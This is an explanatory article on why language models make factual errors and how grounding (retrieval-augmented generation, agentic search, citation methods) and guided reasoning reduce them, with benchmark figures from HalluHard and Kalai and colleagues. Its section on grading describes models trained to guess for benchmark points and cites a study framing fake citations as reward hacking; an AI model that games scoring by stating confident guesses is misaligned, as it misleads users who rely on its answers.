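# Grounding and guided reasoning: how they make language model answers more reliable, what they cost and where they fail

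## Why do language models make mistakes, and what are grounding and guided reasoning meant to do?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models. Many people now ask them factual questions, and wrong answers are hard to notice because they read as fluently as right ones. Grounding and guided reasoning are two families of methods for making the answers more reliable. Grounding gives the model external sources, such as web pages or a firm's own documents, when it is asked a question and has it answer from them. Guided reasoning prescribes, steers or constrains the steps the model takes to reach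 its answer.

A model's answers draw on its parameters and its context. The parameters are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the model's predictions fit a vast collection of text. That collection ends at a date called the training cutoff, so it doesn't cover later events. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its parameters alone. The parameters don't record which document a fact came from, so a model that works only from them can produce a citation only by predicting what one would look like. The context is all the text the model is given when it answers: the prompt (the user's question and any instructions), the earlier conversation, and any documents a person or program has added. Text in the context doesn't change the parameters, so the model retains nothing from a document once it is removed.

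### Four errors about a leave policy

Suppose an employee asks a company's chatbot, "I have taken 18 days of leave this year. How many days can I carry over?" Under section 4 of the staff handbook, everyone gets 25 days a year, and under section 6 they can carry over at most five unused days. The employee has seven days left but can carry over only five.

The chatbot might state a false fact, e.g. that the company lets staff carry over ten days. This is an error because it contradicts the company's actual policy, whether or not the handbook was in the context. The chatbot might also make a claim that the source does not support, such as "five days, with your manager's written approval". Managers may in fact require approval, but the handbook contains nothing about it. Or the chatbot might make a faulty inference, such as "You get 25 days and have taken 18, so you can carry over seven", which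 uses the right figures and subtracts them correctly but leaves out the five-day cap. Finally, the chatbot might give the right answer but cite the wrong place, as in "five days (section 4)" when section 4 gives the annual allowance and has no rule on carrying days over.

One sentence can contain several of these errors, but separating them is useful because they call for different repairs. People who audit model output by hand tend to arrive at similar divisions. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* sorts a model's errors into six kinds, including invented content, misreadings of a source, and logical or interpretive errors made "despite accurate source information". *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or fixed set of test questions, on law, research, medicine and coding. It checks separately whether a cited reference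 is correct and whether it supports the claim. In one of its examples, a model cited a real paper on a question set named SimpleQA, with correct details, but said the set covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not have caught this error.

Much of this is commonly called hallucination. In the broad sense, a hallucination is a plausible statement that neither the facts nor the given sources support, but authors define the term differently. OpenAI's plain-language post *why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. Fan and colleagues count an output as hallucinated if neither the model's parametric knowledge nor the documents in its context support it, and they treat reasoning errors, failed searches and stale training data as separate problems. For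 example, if managers do insist on written approval, the remark about it is not a hallucination under OpenAI's definition, but it may well be one under Fan and colleagues'. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

### Why training leaves false statements behind

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a much-debated explanation of the false statements. Three of its four authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation; the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at the Georgia Institute of Technology. On 22 April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the argument and adds an experiment. The argument has two parts, one for each main stage of training.

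Pretraining, the earlier stage, fits the model to a large body of text. Assume, generously, that every sentence in that text is true. The model will still produce falsehoods, because producing valid statements is in a precise sense harder than recognising them. To show this, Kalai and colleagues set up an imaginary test. Half of its items are true statements from the training distribution, half are plausible errors picked at random, and the task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the labeller: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Their theorem is then

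error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (share of test items mislabelled) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities, at that one threshold, depart from the frequencies in the training text. Both subtracted terms are usually small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates against one right date and an "I don't know", and the standard training objective pushes δ towards zero.

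The factor of two arises because errors make up half the test. Each error has a weight of half of 1/|E| in the test, but the model labels an error as valid only when it assigns it a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates these mislabelled errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test. True statements to which the model assigns too little probability have a similar effect. A well-calibrated model assigns about as much total probability to statements below the 1/|E| threshold as the training text does. The few valid statements below the threshold can account for little of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

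A pretrained model will make mistakes wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. It can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for such arbitrary facts, which is that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The reasoning goes back to an estimator of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of a sample seen only once to estimate the chance that the next draw will be something not in the sample. The share of facts seen once therefore indicates how much the model has never seen, but doesn't identify which facts it will get wrong. Models rarely miss national capitals, which appear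 often in training text, whereas a company's rule on carrying over leave may not appear there even once.

The rule gives only a minimum error rate and leaves some errors unexplained. Web pages, CVs and other publications mention published books and articles many times, so few of them should appear only once in the training text, yet language models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Training text also contains many mistakes, contrary to the generous assumption that it has none, and models repeat them.

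### Why grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce such falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that the falsehoods persist because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know".

Suppose the chatbot's best guess at the carry-over rule has a 20% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading the guess earns on average 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points. Abstention, i.e. declining to answer or saying that the evidence is insufficient, earns 0. The guess wins, and it would win at a 1% chance too. Now let a wrong answer cost three points. The same guess earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, and abstaining is much the better policy. In general, if an error costs L points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which for a penalty of three is 75%. (The 2025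 preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of two. This is a slip, since its own formula gives three.)

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but its scoring guide may rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. They also ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate but made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, GPT-5-mini would score higher, with −4.8 points per hundred questions against −56.2 for o4-mini.

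This establishes what a model would do if training drove it to the best possible benchmark score, but not how much of the guessing in actual models comes from that pressure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for not abstaining as causes, but do not separate the two by experiment. OpenAI also acknowledges in its own post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

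*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Calling an output a guess assumes that the model could have done something else, such as withhold an answer. The paper argues that it could not, because a language model can only generate text. On this view, what OpenAI describes as guessing is all a model can do, and incentives affect the style of its output but not its need to generate.

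A system that only generates text can still output "I don't know", because that is also text. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Their figures for GPT-5-mini are better evidence because they concern a real model, and they show that how often it abstains depends on the scoring rule in the prompt. When the prompt included a rule that abstaining would earn nothing, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. The objection still has some force, because getting a model to abstain on the right questions is harder than getting it to abstain more often. Four frontier models abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, but at penalties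 of three and nine points all four still scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining every time.

Another worry is commercial. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports on an essay by Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, who expects users to abandon a chatbot that declines even 30% of their questions. He adds that measuring uncertainty takes more computation. His claim about users is a forecast, and it may be wrong for people who rely on the answers for their work.

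### What each remedy changes

Grounding changes what the model reads. With the handbook in the context, the answer about leave no longer depends on the training cutoff or on whether the carry-over rule appeared in the training text. This helps with the arbitrary, rarely repeated facts that pretraining handles worst. It does not change how answers are scored, and Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer.

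Guidance changes how the model gets from what it has read to an answer. Its simplest form is a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before the answer. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write a long chain of thought by default, spelled the word out, checked each letter and correctly counted one D. It didn't need a search, and a search might not have helped. For the leave question, guidance could be an instruction to write down the allowance, the days taken and any cap before calculating.

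| Error | Can grounding reach it? | Can guidance reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | Yes, if the source is correct and current | Hardly: no series of steps supplies a fact missing from both parameters and context |
| Claim the source does not support | Partly: the source is there to answer from, but the model can still add to it | Partly: a step can require a passage for every claim |
| Faulty inference | Hardly: grounding supplies the premises, and the model still has to combine them | Yes, by making the model work through the steps that a quick answer skips |
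| Citation to the wrong place | Partly: the model has real section numbers to copy, and can copy the wrong one | Partly: a step can require a comparison of the claim with the cited passage |

"Yes" in the table means that the method acts on the cause of the error, but the error can still occur. Fan and colleagues counted about 30% of claims as hallucinated even for the strongest combination they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. Guidance also raises the question of whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the stated reasoning is the reasoning that produced the answer. None of the four errors covers this. A model could print flawless steps leading to "five days" when something else in its computation had determined the answer.

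Grounding depends on the source being correct and current, as the table's top row shows. Suppose the company raised the cap from five days to eight in January, but the chatbot's context contains last year's handbook. The answer "Five days (section 6)" is then supported, correctly reasoned and correctly cited, but false. A claim is supported when the given source backs it, which anyone can check by comparing the two. Checking whether the claim is also true, meaning that it matches the world, requires evidence beyond the handbook.

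Theorists sometimes merge the two properties on purpose. *Innovation* (2026) observes that an earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Vempala has no separate notion of truth and treats whatever the distribution of training documents contains as fact. Under this definition, a model trained only on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. This makes theorems easier to prove, but it also counts every mistake on Wikipedia as a fact. Similarly, a company that grounds its chatbot in its handbook can test whether the answers match the handbook, but somebody still has to keep the handbook correct.

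## How does grounding supply a model with sources?

The simplest way to ground a chatbot in a staff handbook is to put the whole handbook in the context with every question. A large company's files or the web won't fit, so the system has to select the few relevant pages. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages and places them in the model's input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name. In agentic search, the model itself decides what to search for, reads the results and may search again.

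A RAG system first splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When someone asks a question, it searches the index, often reorders the results, assembles a prompt, generates an answer and attaches citations. Firms can build such a system themselves or rent one. Google's File Search tool, for instance, splits and indexes uploaded files and passes the retrieved passages to a Gemini model.

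### Splitting documents into passages

A search returns passages, also called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. OpenAI's hosted search service uses chunks of 800 tokens by default, with 400 of them repeated from the previous chunk, according to the company's guide, *Retrieval*.

A short passage can closely match a question about its topic, but it may lack the text needed to interpret it. "Staff may carry over at most five of these" is useless if "these" refers to something in the previous chunk. A long passage keeps the surrounding text but also includes irrelevant material and takes up more of the model's context. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes a compromise called small-to-big retrieval, in which the system searches short segments but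 returns a chunk twice as long containing the match.

The other choice is where to cut. Cutting after a fixed number of tokens is easiest, but it splits sentences, so neighbouring chunks are usually made to overlap. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, tested whether overlap helps, using a benchmark of questions with short answers in Wikipedia. An overlap of 20% made no measurable difference to the answers, but it enlarged the index. An overlap of share r multiplies the number of chunks by 1/(1 − r), which is 1.25 for 20% and would be 2 for OpenAI's default of 50%. They also found that cutting at the ends of sentences worked better than cutting at a fixed length. Merging neighbouring sentences with similar meanings, which takes more computation, did no better until the retrieved text exceeded about 5,000 tokens.

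*Breaking It Down* (2025) gives more support to splitting by meaning. On questions about biomedical papers, its own variable-length chunks, averaging 471 tokens, improved both the search and the answers compared with fixed-size chunks. Both studies support cuts that follow the text, but I would test either set of defaults before using it on a staff handbook. Bennani and Moslonka used one small model and one search method based on weighted words, and an embedding search might benefit more from overlap.

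Splitting can also lose an answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that discards fragments of fewer than 20 tokens, and its tests record whether the correct answer is still present after this stage. If "Carry-over: five days maximum" became its own fragment, such a filter would delete it, and later steps could not retrieve it.

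### Indexing by words and by meaning

A keyword index lists, for each word, the passages that contain it. A scoring formula such as BM25 then ranks passages by how often they contain the question's words, giving rare words more weight and correcting for passage length. Keyword search works well for names, section numbers and product codes, but badly when the employee asks about "holiday" and the handbook has only "annual leave".

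An embedding index is meant to solve that problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses lists of 384 numbers, while OpenAI's file search tool uses 256 by default. Longer lists can preserve finer distinctions but take more storage and time to compare.

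Each list is a vector, i.e. a direction and a length, and the usual measure of similarity between a query q and a passage z is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, z) = (q · z) / (|q| × |z|)

The dot product q · z multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and |q| and |z| are the lengths of the vectors. Suppose a query is at (1, 0) and two passages, A and B, are at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). All three have length one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the cosines equal the dot products. A scores 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, B scores 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the search returns A first. Many systems scale every embedding to length one in advance to skip the division.

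OpenAI illustrates the difference between the two indexes with the question "When did we go to the moon?" The sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the question, a sentence naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon has 0.43, and "When I ate the moon cake, it was delicious" has 0.28. Counting shared words reverses this order. The moon cake sentence shares "when", "the" and "moon" with the question, while the lunar landing sentence, which answers it, shares only "the".

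Because each method misses things that the other finds, many systems run both, which is known as hybrid search. The idea is older than RAG, and *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes an earlier question-answering system that combined BM25 with embeddings. BM25 scores and cosines are on different scales, so adding them makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion, the method in OpenAI's service, uses only each passage's position in the two lists:

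score(z) = w₁ / (c + rank by meaning) + w₂ / (c + rank by keywords)

Here w₁ and w₂ are weights that the developer sets, and c is a constant, often 60. With both weights at 1 and c at 60, a passage ranked third in both lists scores 2/63, or about 0.032, while one ranked first in one list and missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. Raising w₂ would suit a parts catalogue, and raising w₁ would suit questions from people who don't know the official terms.

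An index depends on how the documents were split and which network computed the embeddings, so changing either means rebuilding it. Changing the documents themselves takes much less work. When the company raises its carry-over cap, it can add the new handbook and delete the old one without changing the model's parameters. However, OpenAI warns that searches may still return text from a deleted file for a short period.

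### Searching and reranking

People rarely phrase questions the way documents phrase answers, so many systems rewrite the question before searching. In an example from OpenAI's guide, "I'd like to know the height of the main office building" becomes "primary office building height". OpenAI's file search tool also breaks a complex question into several searches and runs them in parallel. The employee's question about leave might become "annual leave allowance" and "carry-over limit". Rewriting can remove words that mattered, such as "this year", but developers can use filters to make up for some of the loss. If each file has a date attached, the system can exclude last year's handbook before it compares any text.

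Lewis and colleagues used an approximate search because comparing a query with 21 million embeddings one by one would be slow. Each embedding in the index is linked to its neighbours, and the program follows these links towards the query. It examines only a small part of the index, but may occasionally miss the closest passage.

The developer also has to decide how many passages to keep. OpenAI's service returns ten results by default and at most 50, and it can drop any result below a minimum score. A higher minimum excludes irrelevant passages but also some useful ones.

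Reranking is a second, slower pass that reorders the search results. The network computes a passage's embedding before anyone has asked a question, so the same embedding has to serve every question. A common type of reranker processes the question and the passage together, which helps it distinguish, for example, a carry-over rule for permanent staff from a nearly identical rule for contractors. Doing this for every passage in the index would take too long, so the reranker processes only the first few dozen results.

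Whether reranking is worth the delay depends on the system. Lewis and colleagues got the best results of their time on several benchmarks without a reranker. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* presents its reranking results cautiously, because its reranker relied on much the same signal as its search and because reordering a few passages has little effect when most of them go into the prompt. Reranking should therefore help most when the search returns many more passages than the prompt can hold.

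### Assembling the prompt

The system now puts the question, the chosen passages and some instructions into one prompt. Bennani and Moslonka tested how much retrieved text to include. They added passages in order of rank up to a budget, which they varied from 500 to 10,000 tokens, and told the model to answer only from the context and to output "NONE" if the context was insufficient. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference was highest at about 2,500 tokens. A looser measure of similarity to the reference answer held steady up to that point and was 4–5% lower at 10,000. Abstentions fell from about 30% at 500 tokens to about 11% at 10,000, but the model gave no more correct answers beyond 2,500. Bennani and Moslonka used a small model, Ministral 8B, and expect the best budget to differ for other models.

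The instructions also have to specify what the model should do when a passage conflicts with its parametric knowledge. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies. The strict prompt makes the documents the primary source of truth even when they appear mistaken, and the soft prompt lets the model's parametric knowledge override them. A company would want something like the strict policy for its own leave rules, since what the model learned in training about leave rules elsewhere is irrelevant. However, a strict prompt also makes the model more likely to repeat an error in the documents.

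### Generating the answer

Lewis and colleagues treated generation as a weighted vote among passages. If x is the question, y an answer and z a passage, then

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x, z), summed over the passages z

The weight p(z|x) is the probability that the search component assigns to the passage, and p(y|x, z) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer given the question and that passage alone. Suppose the search assigns section 6 of the handbook a weight of 0.8 and a page on sick leave 0.2. The model assigns "five days" a probability of 0.9 given section 6, but only 0.1 given the sick leave page. The overall probability of "five days" is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. In practice the sum covers only the top few passages, so the result is approximate.

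Each passage's weight is proportional to e raised to the dot product of its embedding with the query's. For the toy passages A and B, with dot products of 0.8 and 0.6, this gives weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would need a gap of about 1.39 between the dot products. Lewis and colleagues did not scale their embeddings to length one, so larger gaps could easily arise.

Writing the answer's probability this way also let them train the search and the generator together. They needed only pairs of questions and answers, without labels for the right passage, because training shifts weight towards passages that make the correct answer more likely. They trained the network that embeds questions but not the one that embeds passages, since changing the passage network would have meant recomputing the index.

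The formula scores the whole answer with one passage at a time, so an answer gets a low probability when half of it is in one passage and half in another. Suppose an answer has two words and there are two passages, each with a weight of 0.5. With the first passage, the model gives the right first word a probability of 0.9 and the right second word 0.1. With the second passage, the probabilities are reversed. The formula gives the full answer 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. Lewis and colleagues therefore built a second version, RAG-Token, which takes the weighted average at each token. Each word then gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the full answer gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

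In one example, the system wrote a quiz clue that mentioned both *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. One passage had the most weight at the start of the first title, and another had the most at the start of the second. The weights evened out after the start of each title, apparently because the model could complete it from what it had learned in training. On one benchmark, the system also correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, so a model evidently still uses what it learned in training when it is given passages.

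Most current systems place all the passages in one context and generate a single answer, without computing this sum. Fusion-in-Decoder, an intermediate design, processes each passage separately with the question and then generates the answer from all the results together. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) dates this design to 2021.

The single context suits questions like the one about leave, where the answer depends on both the allowance in section 4 and the cap in section 6. A model that reads one passage at a time never has both. However, the newer design lacks the explicit weight on each passage. The search score still determines which passages enter the prompt, but the output doesn't show how much each one contributed to the answer.

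### Letting the model search

A single search isn't enough when the right query depends on something the system hasn't found yet. Suppose section 6 contained only the sentence "The carry-over limit is the one in the agreement for your site". A RAG system that searches once would retrieve that sentence but couldn't then look up the agreement, as a person would.

ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022, lets a model do the same. The prompt contains a few worked examples that alternate written reasoning with actions, and the model continues in that format. It might write that it needs the agreement for the Leeds site and then write a search query. Because the model can only produce text, the surrounding program pauses the generation, runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model then carries on from there until it writes a final answer. In ReAct's question-answering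 tests, the model could search Wikipedia for an article, look up a phrase in it or finish with an answer.

With ReAct, how well the model searches depends on what it can learn from a few examples. Later systems train this skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the choices in rewarded attempts more likely. Search-R1, from 2025, is an early and influential example. The model writes some reasoning, may issue a search query and receive results, and repeats this until it answers. It earns a reward if its answer matches the reference answer. Training then adjusts the model's parameters based on the text the model wrote, including its queries, but not on the retrieved text.

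This doesn't require anyone to write out ideal searches, and the model can discover tactics that its developers never demonstrated. But when the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer read from a good source. Training also involves a great many searches. ZeroSearch, a successor, avoids paying for them by having another language model generate the search results during training. Zhou and colleagues test both systems, along with the newer REDSearcher and Search-P1.

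The large laboratories now offer agentic search as a ready-made tool. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude decides from the prompt whether to search. Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results, and the cycle can repeat several times before Claude answers with citations. Claude is meant to search for news, prices and facts about organisations that may have changed, and to answer directly on established facts and mathematics. A single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. Developers can cap the number of searches and instruct Claude to search more or less readily. If Claude wrongly decides not to search, it answers from parametric knowledge.

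The basic version of the tool puts every search result into the context, including much irrelevant text. In newer versions, Claude writes and runs code that filters the results first. This saves tokens, but anything the code discards by mistake never reaches the model.

OpenAI's tool lets a model search the web, open a page and find text within a page, actions similar to ReAct's. Only reasoning models can open pages and find text in them, and they can refine their searches as they read. Here too the model normally chooses whether to search, although one model that OpenAI keeps for an older interface always searches before it answers. Developers can restrict the search to up to 100 websites, such as those of health agencies for a medical question. Google's tool reports the search queries used for an answer. Its documentation gives the example of a question about who won the 2024 European football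 championship, for which the queries were "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and "who won euro 2024".

Agentic search takes longer than a single retrieval and usually costs more, and the number of steps is hard to predict. For a short question about one handbook, it may find no more than a single search would.

### Whole documents, databases and knowledge graphs

Search is unnecessary when the sources are short enough to include in full. Putting the whole handbook in the context ensures that section 6 is included and lets the model relate the sections to each other. The model then has to process the entire text for every question, though some providers can store a processed document for reuse. Bennani and Moslonka measured a drop in quality at 10,000 tokens, which is a reason to test long contexts before relying on them, but they tested a small model on search results of declining relevance rather than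 on one coherent document.

Some facts are stored in databases rather than documents. The number of days the employee has taken this year, for example, is probably in a personnel database. The model writes a query in a language such as SQL, a program runs it, and the result goes into the context. The database can also count and add exactly, so it can answer "How many people carried over leave last year?" even if nobody has recorded the total. But a query with the wrong date range will return a number that looks just as convincing as the correct one.

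A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. One link might connect the Leeds site to the northern agreement, and another might connect that agreement to a limit of eight days. A program can follow the links to combine facts from separate documents, whereas a passage search would have to find those facts one at a time. A person or another model has to extract the links beforehand, and exceptions and conditions often get lost because they don't fit the format.

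### Attaching citations

There are three main ways to produce citations, however the sources reach the model. The easiest is to have the model write them. Developers number the passages in the prompt and instruct the model to put the right number after each claim. This works with any model and needs no extra software, but the model generates the numbers as it does the rest of the answer, so they can point to the wrong passage or to one that doesn't exist. Quotations the model writes may also differ from the original.

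Another way is to add citations after the answer is finished. A program splits the answer into claims and looks for a passage that supports each one, either by comparing embeddings or by asking a second model. This works on any text, including text that a person wrote. However, the passage it finds may not be the one the claim came from. A chatbot could produce "five days" from parametric knowledge, and the program could still add a citation to section 6. The citation would support the claim but mislead the reader about how the chatbot arrived at it. Comparing embeddings is also a poor test of support, because "at most five days" and "at least five days" are likely to have very similar embeddings.

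Readers often cannot tell from the result whether a system matched its answer to sources during generation or afterward. Google's tool, for example, returns a list that links parts of the answer to numbered sources, and such a list could be produced either way. In Google's example, characters 0 to 85 are linked to one website and characters 86 to 210 to two.

The last way is to return exact quotations. Anthropic's *Citations* describes how this works for documents that a developer supplies. The system splits the documents into sentences, and Claude generates pointers to those sentences as it writes. Software then converts each pointer into a location and copies the text from the original, so the model never retypes it. Developers who run their own search can give Claude the passages they retrieve and get the same kind of citation. The software developer Simon Willison compares the feature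 to Deterministic Quoting, an earlier design by Matt Yeung that also copied quotations from the source but took a lot of work to build.

Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid, and it reports that in its own evaluations the feature was more likely to cite the most relevant passages than prompting alone. The guarantee covers only the existence and wording of the quoted text, so a quotation may not support the claim it is attached to, and some claims may have no citation at all. For example, an answer could say "Five days" and cite "Every employee receives 25 days of leave a year", and the citation would still be valid. Readers can see that mismatch because the text is quoted exactly. If the answer cited only "section 4", they would have to open the handbook to notice it.

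A quotation can still be too short for readers to judge whether it supports the answer. The citations in Anthropic's web search include at most 150 characters of the source, so they may leave out a condition in the next sentence. Citations also omit pages that the model consulted but didn't cite, and one of those pages could contradict the answer. OpenAI lets developers retrieve the complete list of web addresses that the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.

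## How much does grounding reduce errors?

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of grounding by giving models the same questions from their HalluHard benchmark with and without web search. Search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 by about half, from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model, by a little under a third, from 53.8% to 38.2%. Both results depend on what HalluHard counts as an error, and results are quite different on easier questions.

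### What HalluHard measures

The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools by Varun Magesh and colleagues. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. The medical questions come from guidelines that were public before 2023. Fan and colleagues chose older papers so that the models could have learned about them in training. This choice is fair to a model without search, but it leaves out recent events, where search should help most.

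Each conversation has three turns, and a second language model writes the two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields other than coding and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 per field.

The judge is a program built around GPT-5-mini. It extracts claims and their citations from an answer, then searches the web for each cited source in up to five rounds. It can open full web pages and PDFs and keeps about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. If the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim, the claim counts as a hallucination.

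The standard is strict. A claim fails if the source supports only part of it, and may fail if its reference contains a small error. In one case, the judge rejected a reference to a real physics paper because the answer gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. Statements such as "I would need to check this" don't count as hallucinations.

Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks the whole answer for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist. It counts the answer as a hallucination if it finds even one.

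To test the judge, two postgraduate students independently checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on whether the source supported the claim in 92.5% of cases, and the judge agreed with their consensus in 87.9%. On whether the reference was correct, the figures were 93.5% and 97.0%. An older program, SAFE, reached only 81.8% on support, partly because it reads search engine snippets instead of the full source. In law, another person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 86% of those on support.

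So the judge disagrees with humans on roughly one in eight verdicts about support. It was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, so its mistakes partly cancel out. They could hardly account for a fall of 30 points, but they make a difference of two or three points hard to interpret.

### Where search helped and where it didn't

The averages conceal large differences between fields, as these hallucination rates from Fan and colleagues show:

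| Field | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

Search greatly reduced both models' error rates in research and medicine, but the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 Thinking in law and for Opus 4.5 in coding. Neither rise is good evidence that search did harm, because chance alone could easily produce a gap of about three points with 1,500 independent claims in each condition, or about five points with 600 coding answers. Both margins are wider in practice because claims from the same conversation aren't independent.

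Adding search to Opus 4.5 reduced errors more than switching from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.5 did. Without search, Haiku 4.5, the smallest current Claude model in the test, had an average error rate of 79.5%, about 20 percentage points higher than Opus 4.5. Search lowered Opus 4.5's rate by 30 points.

Only these two models, both from late 2025, were tested with search, because the judge couldn't open the links that Google's search tool returned for Gemini and the open-weight models had no built-in search. Later models may do better with or without search.

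### Correct references and supported claims

Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. With search, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a nonexistent or incorrect reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the first share fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and the second from 73.8% to 51.6%.

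These categories overlap, because the judge normally treats a claim as unsupported when its reference is wrong. Subtracting the share of wrong references from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real work correctly but misreport what it contains:

| Out of 100 claims on research questions | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
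|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 39 | 45 | 16 |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28 | 47 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6 | 46 | 47 |

(The last row adds up to 99 because of rounding.)

Search nearly eliminated wrong references for both models. It also halved the number of Opus 4.5's claims that had a correct reference but weren't supported by it. That number hardly changed for GPT-5.2 Thinking, so a larger proportion of its remaining errors involved a real paper. These errors are harder to catch, because a reader has to read the paper to find them, whereas searching for the title is enough to expose an invented paper.

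### Does asking for citations penalise models without search?

A model without search has to produce references from what it learned in training, so it may cite the wrong textbook for a true statement about survival analysis. HalluHard counts this as a hallucination even though the statement is true. The 60% hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 is therefore not the share of its claims that were false.

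Fan and colleagues require citations because they want to know whether a claim is grounded in the model's training data, which nobody outside the laboratories can search. A citation gives the judge something to check. The model can also avoid the penalty by marking a source as uncertain.

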